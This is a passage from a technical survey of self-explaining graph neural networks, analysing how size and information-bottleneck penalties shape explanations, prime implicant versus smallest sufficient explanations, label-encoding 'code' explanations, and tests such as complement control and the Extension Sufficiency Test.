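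That fails when several patterns cause the same label. Suppose half of all molecules are mutagenic, half of these because of NO₂ and the other half because of NH₂. Compare a selection that shows the responsible group with one that shows the same carbon bond in every mutagenic molecule, and nothing in the others:

| Selection | Bits about the label | Bits about the graph | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
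| The responsible group, or nothing | 1 | 1.5 | $1-1.5\beta$ |
| A carbon bond if mutagenic, or nothing | 1 | 1 | $1-\beta$ |

The carbon bond scores higher for any positive $\beta$, although it has nothing to do with mutation. It works as a code for the label. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, prove more generally that for any task where the label is a function of the graph, the bottleneck has an optimal solution that reveals only the label. This solution may consist of a few disconnected edges. Even with one pattern per label, such a code scores the same as the true cause, so the recovery theorem does not guarantee that a method will find the cause.

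The theorem can also fail when labels are noisy. Suppose there are two equally common motifs, one per class, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The motif then carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and 1 bit about the graph. For any $\beta$ above 0.53, selecting nothing scores higher than selecting the motif, which contradicts the theorem. The proof doesn't account for the fact that, even when the label is known, the graph helps to show whether that label is wrong. This matters less in practice, because GSAT's $\beta$ is usually far below 0.53.

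Huang and colleagues address this by testing each subgraph on the original model, which never learned the code. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already do this, but GSAT trains its predictor alongside the extractor, so the two could learn a code together. Random sampling makes that harder. For example, if the carbon bond appears in every mutagenic molecule but also in 70% of samples from non-mutagenic molecules, its presence is only weak evidence of the label.

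### Do the two penalties favour the same subgraph?

Azzolin and colleagues argue that L1 and KL penalties favour the same explanations despite their different forms. Their theorem assumes a classifier that gives the true label for any graph, and a system that makes no errors. It also assumes that each edge has one of two scores, which are 0 and 1 under L1, and $r$ and 1 under GSAT. If $R$ is the set of edges with a score of 1 and $E$ is the set of all edges, the penalties become

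$$\text{L1: }\;\lambda\frac{|R|}{|E|}\qquad\qquad \text{KL: }\;\lambda\,|R|\log\frac1r.$$

Both are proportional to the number of selected edges. Since the predictions are already perfect, the total loss is lowest for the smallest sufficient explanation, which is the smallest subgraph that yields the same prediction on its own. Azzolin and colleagues call this a trivial explanation. The keep-rate changes only the loss added by each selected edge, which is 0.69 at $r=0.5$, 0.36 at $r=0.7$ and 0.11 at $r=0.9$.

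The result depends on giving unselected edges a score of $r$. If GSAT scored them 0, each would add 1.20 to the penalty at $r=0.7$, compared with 0.36 for a selected edge, so the penalty would be lowest when the explanation included the whole graph.

But if unselected edges have a score of 0.7, they reach the classifier 70% of the time. The proof treats the classifier as receiving only $R$, whereas in GSAT's training it also receives a random sample of the other edges. For the prediction to be right in every sample, the selected edges must determine the label whichever other edges appear. The smallest selection that does so is a prime implicant explanation, meaning that no part of it can be removed without losing this guarantee.

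Suppose a star graph like those in the GraphMask study has six red edges and three blue ones, and the label is whether red edges outnumber blue. If the classifier sees only the selected edges, one red edge is enough. If the other edges can appear at random, the selection needs four red edges so that red ones still outnumber blue when all three blue edges appear. The KL penalty therefore favours a larger and more informative explanation than the theorem implies, though it still leaves out two red edges and all the blue ones.

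In other cases, the theorem's conclusion holds. Suppose either of two edges is enough for a label, as with "awful" and "dreadful". Let the loss be 1 whenever both are missing, and let $\beta$ be 0.01:

| Probabilities of the two edges | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.0900 |
| 1 and 0.7 | 0.0036 |
| 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.0058 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.0071 |

The lowest loss comes from selecting one edge and leaving the other at 0.7, just as a size penalty would select only one.

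But GSAT may not be able to make that selection. With the two-layer GIN, it scores each edge using only what lies within two steps of the edge's ends. If the two edges have identical surroundings, they must get the same score, and the best shared score is about 0.97, so the explanation shows both. Similarly, GSAT has to score NH₂ highly in molecules where NH₂ is the only cause, so it will also score NH₂ highly in a molecule that has NO₂ several bonds away.

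Huang and colleagues prove that explainers with this kind of limited view, such as PGExplainer, can't be optimal when several motifs cause one label and the size cap leaves room for only one. They treat the limited view as a flaw because they want the explanation to be a single motif, but it is an advantage for a reader who wants all the model's reasons. It may also help explain the pictures of separate houses, since GSAT can't highlight one house and ignore an identical one elsewhere.

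### When no single edge matters much

Random dropping also works poorly when the evidence is spread over many edges. In the graph with six red edges and three blue ones, keeping each edge with probability 0.7 preserves the red majority in 88% of samples. With sixty red edges and thirty blue ones, it does so almost always. Raising any edge's probability above 0.7 then gains almost nothing, so GSAT would give the relevant edges about the same score as irrelevant green ones. An L1 penalty would instead select too few edges.

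In *i-WiViG*, Obadic, Kangin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in graphs made from images, where nodes are image patches and many edges are redundant. They trained GSAT with $r=0.5$ on three datasets, and its average edge scores were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.00. They then measured performance while adding edges in order of score, and again while removing them in the same order. Each figure below is the area under the resulting performance curve. A good explanation has a high value for adding, because performance rises quickly, and a low value for removing, because it falls quickly.

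| Dataset | GSAT, adding | GSAT, removing | i-WiViG, adding | i-WiViG, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of scenes | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Aerial images | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Ratings of neighbourhoods | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The edges GSAT ranked highest mattered almost no more than those it ranked lowest. This may be partly due to its training, since a network trained with edges randomly missing should also be less affected by the removal of the top-ranked ones.

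Obadic and colleagues' own method, i-WiViG, replaces the KL term with what they call a sparsity loss:

$$\lambda_G\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\lambda_B\sum_i (p_i-B)^2.$$

The first part favours scores near 0 or 1, and the second is meant to control how many edges remain. But the average scores were 0.40, 0.49 and 0.70, so the selections were not consistently smaller than GSAT's. The main change was that the standard deviations rose to between 0.35 and 0.41. The improvement seems to come from separating the edges more clearly, not from selecting fewer of them.

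It is unclear how the printed formula separates the scores. With their classification settings ($B=0.7$, $\lambda_B=0.1$ and $\lambda_G=0.01$), the loss on each edge has a single minimum at about 0.72, so it should pull scores together much as GSAT does. The separation would make more sense if their code applied the formula's second part to the average score rather than to each edge.

### Varied causes and repeated scoring

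In *TopInG*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GSAT on graphs with more than one kind of motif. They argue that earlier self-explaining GNNs rely, explicitly or implicitly, on the assumption that nearly the same pattern explains every graph in a class. Their method, TopInG, learns an order for adding edges to build up the graph, starting with the most important. It rewards a clear difference between the connected pieces and loops that appear early and those that appear late. The table gives explanation AUC. GSAT and TopInG use the same GNN design, and MAGE is a post-hoc explainer.

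| Method | One type of motif | House and grid | House or grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 98.6 | 92.9 | 83.6 |
| TopInG | 99.2 | 95.4 | 88.6 |
| MAGE | 82.7 | 99.95 | 99.93 |

GSAT did worst when either motif could account for the label, the case in which the recovery theorem's assumption fails. It still ranked most of the relevant edges above the others. MAGE's near-perfect scores on the last two datasets are also evidence against the claim that explaining a fixed GNN is inherently worse.

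TopInG also makes assumptions about size. Xin and colleagues prove that the true explanation is the unique optimum of their loss, but only if it has fewer edges than the rest of the graph and contains nothing unnecessary. In practice, TopInG also encourages the edge scores to form two equally weighted clusters, around 0.25 and 0.75. Xin and colleagues say this prevents the scores from collapsing to a single value, as GSAT's can without careful tuning.

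Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, keep GSAT but apply its scoring step repeatedly. After the first round, they weight the edges by their scores, score the weighted graph again, and multiply the new scores by the old ones. Without further training, this raised the explanation AUC on Spurious-Motif at $b=0.9$ from 72.0 to 80.5 with the GIN design. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 44.0% compared with 44.2%.

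Multiplication never raises a score. An edge that gets 0.7 each time falls to 0.49 after two rounds and 0.24 after four, while an edge that always gets 1 stays at 1. The procedure therefore moves unselected edges towards zero, as a size penalty would, but only after the GNN has learned from nearly complete graphs. The improvement disappeared when new scores replaced the old ones instead of multiplying them. With GIN, however, the extra pruning lowered performance from 73.8 to 68.3 on one molecule dataset and from 62.5 to 57.0 on another.

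## What does the smallest sufficient explanation leave out?

A self-explaining GNN that predicts perfectly and selects hard subgraphs minimises its loss, under either an L1 or an information penalty, by choosing the smallest sufficient explanation. Azzolin and colleagues, who proved this, also compared such explanations with two more demanding kinds. For a classifier $g$ and a graph $G$, the definitions are:

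- **Smallest sufficient explanation:** a subgraph $R$ with $g(R)=g(G)$, when no smaller subgraph of $G$ gets that label.
- **Prime implicant explanation:** a subgraph $R$ for which $g(R')=g(G)$ for every $R'$ with $R\subseteq R'\subseteq G$, when no smaller part of $R$ has this property.
- **Faithful explanation:** a subgraph that is both sufficient and necessary, as measured by how often the label changes under random deletions outside and inside it.

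Checking whether $R$ is sufficient in the first sense takes one run of the classifier, on $R$ alone. The prime implicant condition also covers $R$ combined with any of the other parts of the graph. (In the published version of their paper, Azzolin and colleagues call the first kind "minimal explanations", although prime implicants are minimal too.)

### One triangle, two classifiers

A triangle graph has three nodes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with an edge between each pair. One classifier outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another outputs "yes" if no node is isolated, so both output "yes" for the triangle. A subgraph may leave out nodes as well as edges, but deleting an edge does not delete the nodes at its ends.

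Both classifiers output "yes" for the edge $ab$ with its two nodes and "no" for a single node. The same is true of the other two edges, so the classifiers have the same smallest sufficient explanations.

For the first classifier, $ab$ is also a prime implicant, since adding more of the triangle cannot remove the edge. For the second, it is not, because adding node $c$ without its edges changes the answer to "no". Two edges, such as $ab$ and $bc$, touch all three nodes, so nothing added from the triangle can leave a node isolated.

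| Explanation of "yes" for the triangle | At least one edge | No node is isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient | one edge | one edge |
| Prime implicant | one edge | two edges |
| Smallest with a faithfulness score above zero | three edges | two edges |

Looking at more graphs would not help. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the two classifiers have the same smallest sufficient explanations for every graph on which they agree: any single edge if the answer is "yes", and any single node if it is "no". The classifiers disagree on some graphs, such as a triangle with a fourth, unconnected node, but there we can already tell them apart by their predictions.

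The second classifier's "no" answers also get odd explanations. In a graph with one edge $u_1u_2$ and an isolated node $u_3$, the obvious reason for "no" is $u_3$. But $u_1$ taken alone is isolated too, so $u_1$ is also a smallest sufficient explanation. The only prime implicant is $u_3$, because adding $u_2$ and the edge to $u_1$ changes the answer to "yes".

### Why motifs are the easy case

If a classifier detects five-node cycles, the smallest subgraph it classifies as positive is one such cycle. Adding other parts of the graph cannot destroy the cycle, and removing any of its edges breaks it, so the cycle is also a prime implicant. Azzolin and colleagues prove that smallest sufficient explanations and prime implicants coincide for any rule of the form "there are some nodes such that…", which includes the motif rules behind many GNN benchmarks.

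As stated, the theorem also covers rules that require an edge to be absent, and it can fail for these if explanations may drop individual edges. For example, suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if some node has two neighbours with no edge between them. It outputs "yes" for a triangle $abc$ with an extra edge $cd$, since $b$ and $d$ are both neighbours of $c$ but not of each other. It also outputs "yes" for the edges $ab$ and $bc$ alone, and for no smaller subgraph. But adding $ca$ completes the triangle and changes the output to "no", so the pair is not a prime implicant. The theorem holds for motifs defined only by the nodes and edges they contain.

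It also applies only to "yes" answers. If a graph has no five-node cycle, none of its subgraphs has one either, so any single node is enough to get "no". Prime implicants have the same problem because they too contain only parts of the existing graph and cannot show what is missing.

Motifs are easy because adding to the graph can't reverse a "yes". With other rules it can, and then the two kinds of explanation may differ greatly in size. These are examples for a connected graph of 100 nodes, 60 red and 40 blue, that contains a five-node cycle:

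| Rule for "yes" | Smallest sufficient explanation | Prime implicant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a five-node cycle | the cycle | the cycle |
| At least as many red nodes as blue | 1 red node | 40 red nodes |
| No node is isolated | 1 edge | 50 to 99 edges |
| The graph is connected | 1 node | 99 edges |

Some rules outside the motif family cause no trouble. Azzolin and colleagues give the example of "exactly one node is red", for which both kinds of explanation are the red node.

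### Redundant causes and the necessity score

A prime implicant can still leave out reasons, as "awful" alone did in the restaurant review. If any one of a molecule's three NO₂ groups is enough for the label, each group is a separate prime implicant. An explanation that shows only one group then has zero necessity, because removing that group leaves two others that preserve the label.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation has necessity above zero only if it overlaps every prime implicant in the graph. One bond from each NO₂ group would meet that condition without showing any group in full. To be fully sufficient as well, the explanation would need one complete group and at least part of each of the others.

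They compute the two scores as

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=e^{-s},\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=1-e^{-n},$$

where $s$ is the share of random changes outside $R$ that alter the label, and $n$ is the share of random changes inside $R$ that do. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two scores. The paper describes necessity as reaching 1 when every change inside $R$ alters the label. But $n$ is then 1, so the printed formula gives $1-1/e$, or about 0.63. Sufficiency likewise cannot fall below 0.37, and faithfulness cannot exceed 0.77.

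The formulas come from *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It measures how far the model's output probabilities move, using divergences that can grow without limit, so an exponential is useful for mapping them into the range from 0 to 1. The later paper keeps the exponential, although it counts only whether the label changes, a quantity that already lies in that range.

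The error does not affect the zero scores, since $n=0$ still gives zero necessity, but it can affect rankings. Suppose changes outside explanation A alter the label 90% of the time, and changes inside it always do. For explanation B, changes outside never alter the label, and changes inside alter it 30% of the time. The printed formulas give A a faithfulness of 0.49 and B 0.41. Using the plain shares, $1-s$ and $n$, gives A 0.18 and B 0.46.

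The necessity score also depends on how much each random change deletes. For the prediction "at least one edge", the whole triangle has nonzero necessity only if the test sometimes deletes all three edges at once. If the test deletes one edge at a time, every explanation of that prediction has zero necessity.

### What stronger explanations cost

Both alternatives can be too large to read. A prime implicant for "no node is isolated" grows with the graph, and an explanation of "at least one edge" has no necessity unless it contains every edge. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues found a more general version of this problem. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they give different outputs for different graphs. For these GNNs, any change outside an explanation alters the output at least slightly, so only the whole graph is strictly sufficient for the exact output.

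They are also hard to find. Checking a candidate directly means running the model on every combination of the remaining parts. Shortcuts exist for some simple models. According to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023), finding one prime implicant is easy for a decision tree but NP-hard for logical formulas in general, so no fast method is known or expected. This is because a formula that is always true has the empty explanation as its only prime implicant, so a fast way to find prime implicants would also recognise such formulas quickly.

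Finding the smallest prime implicant is even harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) places this problem for basic neural networks in a class that most theorists believe is harder than NP. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the result to continuous inputs.

They also prove that it is NP-hard to achieve the weaker goal of finding the smallest set of inputs that preserves the prediction when fixed baseline values replace the rest. For $n$ inputs and any positive $\epsilon$, finding a set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest size is also NP-hard. Since the full input is at most $n$ times as large as the smallest set, no fast method can guarantee a result much better than showing every input. These are worst-case results, and particular networks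 may be much easier to explain.

### Guarantees for tables and images

In tabular data, inputs outside an explanation can take other values rather than being removed. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) gives the standard definition of an abductive explanation. When the selected inputs are fixed, the prediction must stay the same for every possible value of the others, and no selected input may be superfluous.

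*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives an example of a classifier rejecting a university applicant. The rejection has two prime implicants. One is a failed essay and a failed interview, and the other is an SAT score below 1450, a medium grade average and the failed interview. The smaller one leaves out the test score and the grades. An applicant who saw only that explanation might write a better essay, and the classifier would reject them again. Only the failed interview is in both explanations, so passing the interview is the only single change that would invalidate both.

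In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) compute prime implicants for images with a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a neural network's output. Their method starts with every pixel selected and considers them one by one. It drops a pixel if the verifier can prove that the prediction will hold when that pixel and those already dropped are free to vary. At the end, no remaining pixel can be dropped without losing the guarantee, but a different order might have produced a smaller explanation. In the restaurant review, a search like this that tried "awful" first would drop it and keep "dreadful".

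To save time, the method first merges neurons that behave alike. The reduced network gives a range that always contains the original network's output, so any guarantee for the reduced network also holds for the original. When the range is too wide to tell whether a guarantee holds, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

On MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, explanations found with the merging averaged 204 pixels after a 100-second limit, compared with 409 without it. With no limit, the average image took about two minutes. A traffic-sign image took almost three hours, compared with six and a half without merging. *FAME* (2026) still tests its newer method on digits and traffic signs. The method relies on a final run of an older tool, VeriX+, to ensure that no pixel is superfluous.

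The guarantee is also limited because it covers only changes that keep the unselected pixels within a set distance of their original values. If no change within that distance could alter the label, the explanation would contain no pixels, regardless of what the network had used to recognise the image. The distance has to be chosen, like the size penalty in other methods.

Methods that test samples of possible changes are usually much faster but rarely meet even this limited standard. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked two of them, including the search that Carter and colleagues used on beer reviews. In each dataset, they could confirm that the explanation was sufficient for no more than 25% of the images.

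Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a network to output its own explanation, with an L1 penalty on the explanation's size. On MNIST, the explanations averaged 1.4% of the image, or about 11 pixels, and preserved the prediction in 99% of cases. Each took about a millionth of a second to generate. On ImageNet, they averaged 0.5% of the image and preserved 81% of predictions, and training this way lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points.

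Those percentages come from a test that attacked the unselected pixels and counted an explanation as sufficient if the attack failed, which is weaker than a proof. Anchors, one of the sampling methods, scored 98% on MNIST under this test, though the verifier had confirmed at most a quarter of its explanations. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap.

The size of the explanation also depended heavily on what replaced the other pixels. In versions trained on MNIST, the explanation averaged 0.7% of the image when random values replaced them and 24% when zeros did. Because the same network learns both to select pixels and to classify from them, the few pixels it selects could partly encode the label.

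### A separate channel for rules

Azzolin and colleagues respond to these drawbacks by not using the subgraph alone to explain a prediction. Their Dual-Channel GNN pairs a self-explaining GNN with a linear model whose only input is the sum of all node features. If the features are colours, the sum counts the nodes of each colour, so the linear model can learn a rule such as "at least as many red nodes as blue". A small network combines the two channels' predictions and shows how much it relies on each.

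They tested this design on three synthetic datasets, with GSAT as one of the self-explaining GNNs:

| Dataset and label | Accuracy of GSAT alone | Accuracy with both channels | Channel used | Accuracy after removing the rule channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes: at least as many red nodes as blue | 99% | 100% | rule | 50% |
| TopoFeature: a cycle and at least two red nodes | 99% | 100% | both | 60% |
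| GOODMotif: which of three motifs is present | 93% | 93% | subgraph | 93% |

The gains in accuracy are tiny, but the model relied on the right channel each time. On RedBlueNodes, GSAT alone gave most edges a score near 0.3, its keep-rate for that dataset, and its explanations showed no clear pattern. The linear model's weights showed the rule directly. On TopoFeature, the linear model learned a threshold of 1.23 red nodes, which means "at least two".

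The rule channel had a larger effect when the test graphs differed from the training graphs. Azzolin and colleagues also built SMGNN, a self-explaining GNN that scores edges as GSAT does but uses an L1 penalty. Adding the rule channel raised its accuracy on larger TopoFeature graphs from 55% to 93%, but lowered it from 62% to 43% on one of the two altered versions of GOODMotif.

On five real datasets, the second channel changed the scores by two points at most, usually within the variation between runs. The most informative dataset was AIDS, which contains chemical compounds labelled by their activity against HIV. The linear model did well, but its weights were spread over too many atom types to read as a rule. Azzolin and colleagues then gave every node an extra feature equal to 1, so that the sum included the number of atoms, and penalised complexity more heavily. The resulting rule was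 a cut-off at about 13 atoms, with an F1 score of 99%. The self-explaining GNNs alone fell to about 70% under the stronger penalty.

Highlighting part of a molecule could not have conveyed that rule. But the researchers knew from earlier work that the number of atoms was enough, and they added a feature to express it. They also left out the one or two runs in ten in which the model did not select the rule channel.

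The faithfulness test compared each model's explanations with randomly shuffled ones. A ratio of 0 means the shuffled explanations were far less faithful, and a ratio of 1 means they were just as faithful. On TopoFeature, the second channel improved SMGNN's ratio from 0.65 to 0.04. GSAT's average ratio hardly changed, from 0.42 to 0.39, though it improved clearly except when the test deleted only 1% of the graph at a time.

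On GOODMotif, a pure motif task where the smallest sufficient explanation should work best, SMGNN's ratio was 1.00 with or without the second channel. The theorem describes the explanation that minimises the loss in ideal conditions, and a trained model may not produce that explanation.

Dual-Channel GNNs also leave some of the original problems unsolved. The linear model could not express the second triangle rule, because a sum of node features can't show whether any node is isolated unless a feature already records it. The second channel doesn't help with redundant motifs either, since the subgraph channel is still encouraged to select one NO₂ group and omit the other two.

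## What goes wrong when the size penalty is too strong or too weak?

A size penalty that is too strong can remove some of a model's reasons from the explanation. Worse, in a self-explaining GNN, it can lead the extractor to select an irrelevant part of the graph and use it as a signal for the label. A penalty that is too weak leaves irrelevant edges in the explanation, and these edges may change whenever someone retrains the model.

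### A green node that stands for "no"

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first problem with a dataset called RBGV. Each graph is a random network of red and blue nodes, and its label is positive if the blue nodes outnumber the red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both without edges. Because these two nodes are in every graph, they carry no information about the label.

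A self-explaining GNN can still classify every graph correctly while its explanations show only these two nodes. The extractor receives the whole graph, so it can compare the red and blue counts and select the violet node if blue is ahead and the green node otherwise. The classifier receives only the selected node and predicts "positive" for violet and "negative" for green. The node is therefore a code for the result of the extractor's count. The carbon bond that marked mutagenic molecules under the information bottleneck was the same kind of code.

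Such an explanation can pass simple tests of sufficiency and necessity. For example, the explanation for a graph with more red nodes than blue might be the green node. Keeping only that node leaves no red or blue nodes, which counts as negative, so the prediction stays negative. Removing only the green node changes the prediction, because the extractor loses its signal for "negative" and the classifier cannot determine the class.

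Azzolin and colleagues prove that this solution is optimal for five self-explaining designs, including GSAT and SMGNN. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The graph fully determines the label.
- The extractor gives each node one of two scores, as in the theorem on smallest sufficient explanations.
- The selection is never empty.
- Every graph contains the same set of marker nodes, one for each class, which the paper calls an anchor set.

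Under these assumptions, an extractor that selects the marker for the correct class, paired with a classifier that maps each marker to its class, reaches the lowest possible expected loss. Every prediction is correct, so the classification loss is zero. The extractor selects a single node, so the penalty is $\lambda/|V|$ in SMGNN for a graph with $|V|$ nodes and $\lambda\log(1/r)$ in GSAT with keep-rate $r$. No non-empty selection has a lower penalty.

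Other codes achieve the same optimal loss, such as selecting one red node for "negative" and one blue node for "positive", or swapping the meanings of green and violet. Two equally good models could therefore show the same node as the reason for opposite labels.

The theorem also extends to graphs with no shared marker nodes, as long as each graph contains some subgraph that the extractor can reserve for that graph's label. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true cause, using them as a code gives a loss no higher than showing the true cause. Under SMGNN's size penalty, the code's loss is lower if the subgraphs are smaller. In a 30-atom molecule, showing all three atoms of an NO₂ group adds $2\lambda/30$ more to the loss than showing a single carbon atom as a code. The difference is less than 0.0001 at $\lambda=0.001$ and about 0.007 at $\lambda=0.1$, so a stronger penalty pushes training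 more strongly toward the code. Azzolin and colleagues used both values for molecules, in different experiments.

Training may still not find this solution, and some GNNs could not represent it, because the extractor has to score the green node differently depending on the red and blue counts. Azzolin and colleagues used a GNN in which every layer also adds up information from all the nodes, so the counts can reach even an isolated node. In a GNN that passes messages only along edges, the isolated green node would get the same score in every graph and could not signal anything. A node with neighbours could still carry a code based on the part of the graph within a few steps of it.

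Anyone who controls the training can also plant misleading explanations deliberately, usually with little loss of accuracy.

### The same code in text, and a remedy

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, had already described this problem, which they call degeneration, in text classifiers like the beer-rating system. Suppose the generator selects only the first word of a review for one label and only the last word for the other. The selection is as small and unbroken as possible and predicts the label perfectly, but it doesn't show why the review has that label.

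Their remedy, complement control, adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out. The generator is trained to make this network fail. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction loss on the selected words and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the loss on the rest, the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}+\lambda_g\max\big(0,\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}+h\big)$$

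plus size and continuity terms. The second term is zero once the left-out words predict the label worse than the selected words by a margin $h$. A first-word or last-word code leaves all the useful words outside, so it incurs this penalty.

Yu and colleagues tested the remedy on two kinds of generator. One worked like Lei and colleagues' generator. The other also received a label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full review, which should make a code easier to learn. The table shows results for beer appearance, with 10% of the words selected. The classifier's accuracy on full reviews was 87.6%.

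| Generator | Accuracy | Selected words that annotators had also marked |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the text | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Receives the text, with complement control | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Receives the text and predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Receives the text and predicted label, with complement control | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Giving the generator the label raised accuracy by five points but made the selected words much less plausible. Someone who chose between these systems by accuracy would have picked the one with the worst explanations. Complement control restored most of the plausibility and lowered accuracy by about one point.

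Even with complement control, the selection missed some useful words. On a harder version of the task, with about eight words selected per review, a predictor that read only the left-out words was right 73.6% of the time with complement control and 85.8% without it. With no words to read, it was right about 51% of the time. People who read only the left-out words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time with the complete system and 63.5% with the simpler generator.

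Complement control does not correct a size limit that is too strict. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection minimises the objective if it is sufficient, leaves too little information outside it to predict the label, and stays within the limits on size and continuity. But such a selection may not exist. With a limit of one word, the restaurant review has no solution, because either "awful" or "dreadful" must stay outside the selection, and either word is enough to predict the label.

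It can also pad explanations. In one example, the task was to name the relation between "software" and "company" in a sentence about someone working at a software company to pay off college loans. The complete system also selected "working" and "loans". Yu and colleagues suspect that such words happen to correlate with the labels in this dataset. If so, the generator has to select them to keep them from the third network, even if the main predictor doesn't need them. Azzolin and colleagues raise the same objection.

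### Putting the rest of the graph back

Azzolin and colleagues do not change the training. They propose a test for finished explanations, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation $R$, puts back various parts of the rest of the graph $G$, and records the largest change in the model's output:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big).$$

Here $f$ is the whole model, including the extractor, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. If $d$ counts only label changes, EST is zero when the label is the same for every $G'$. This is the main condition for a prime implicant explanation, which must also contain nothing superfluous.

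There are usually too many graphs $G'$ to try them all, so the researchers draw 50 at random. For each draw, they keep each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then do the same for the remaining edges. The test rejects the explanation if any draw changes the label or leaves the model's prediction close to undecided. The rejection ratio is the share of graphs whose explanations the test rejects.

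Sampling makes the test miss some bad explanations. Suppose a graph has 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, and the explanation is the violet node. A single draw has about a 2.8% chance of removing the blue majority, so the chance that at least one of 50 draws removes it is about 76%. With 30 red nodes instead of 40, the chance over 50 draws is only about 5%, although the violet node is an equally bad explanation in both graphs. A rejection ratio of 50% on RBGV could therefore occur even if every explanation were a code.

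The test can also reject good explanations, because the deletions can create unfamiliar graphs and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation. They checked for false alarms using models trained to give explanations that include everything needed for the label, such as all the blue nodes in a positive graph. EST rejected about 1% of these explanations on RBGV and between 1% and 7% on graphs of handwritten digits. These rates are reassuring, but the explanations were large and left little to delete, so false alarms may be more common for small ones.

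Padding is invisible to EST. If the explanation is the whole graph, there is nothing to put back and the test always passes.

### Explanations from models tuned for small selections

Azzolin and colleagues then trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN normally, without planting explanations. They chose settings intended to encourage small selections without lowering accuracy much. For DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes, they reduced that share to between 1% and 10%.

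The researchers used four datasets: RBGV, MNISTsp (graphs of handwritten digits), MUTAG (mutagenicity molecules) and SST2P (short texts with positive or negative sentiment). They gave each SST2P text exactly one comma and one full stop, both as isolated nodes, so that punctuation could not reveal the label. They assessed only the models that had learned their task.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST | Typical selection in the runs shown |
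|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | one red node or one blue node |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | the violet node for "negative", one blue node for "positive" |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet for "negative", nothing for "positive" |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit and some background |
| MNISTsp | DIR | 20.0% | not assessed | – |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
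| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | individual atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen |
| MUTAG | DIR | 53.5% | not assessed | – |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | individual atoms, such as carbon and hydrogen |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | the whole text |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | punctuation for "negative", often common function words for "positive" |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |

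The clearest codes, the green and violet nodes that SMGNN and DIR selected on RBGV, arose without anyone planting them. SMGNN went beyond what the theorem allows by using an empty selection to signal "positive", which adds nothing to the size penalty.

A high rejection ratio does not always indicate a code. On RBGV, GSAT typically selected one red node in a negative graph and one blue node in a positive one. Each node has a relevant colour and is a smallest sufficient explanation, but EST rejects it because it does not show that the model compared the numbers of red and blue nodes.

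SMGNN's scores on MNISTsp were so low that no patch reached the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the researchers rescaled each graph's scores to run from 0 to 1 before applying it. The classifier itself received the original low scores, so it may have used faint information from the whole picture, not just the few patches above the cut-off. But SMGNN ranked the patches badly even before any cut-off was applied. Its AUC for ranking digit patches above the background was 43.2, which is worse than guessing, whereas GSAT's was 82.5.

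On MUTAG, the true reasons are unknown, and some of the rejections may be false alarms. On SST2P, the function words may be more informative than they look. A language model computed each word's numbers from its context, so the node for "the" can carry some of the sentiment of the surrounding words. The nodes for the comma and full stop cannot, because their numbers are fixed.

Three combinations of model and dataset passed the test almost every time, and two of them produced what look like good explanations. GSAT selected the digits on MNISTsp, and SMGNN selected words a person might choose on SST2P. The researchers had not strengthened the penalty beyond its ordinary setting in either case. They had made it a hundred times stronger for SMGNN on MNISTsp and MUTAG, where most explanations failed.

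That pattern fits the theory, but it does not come from a controlled comparison. Azzolin and colleagues did not report rejection ratios for SMGNN at the weaker settings. GSAT had ordinary settings on all four datasets, yet most of its explanations failed on RBGV and MUTAG.

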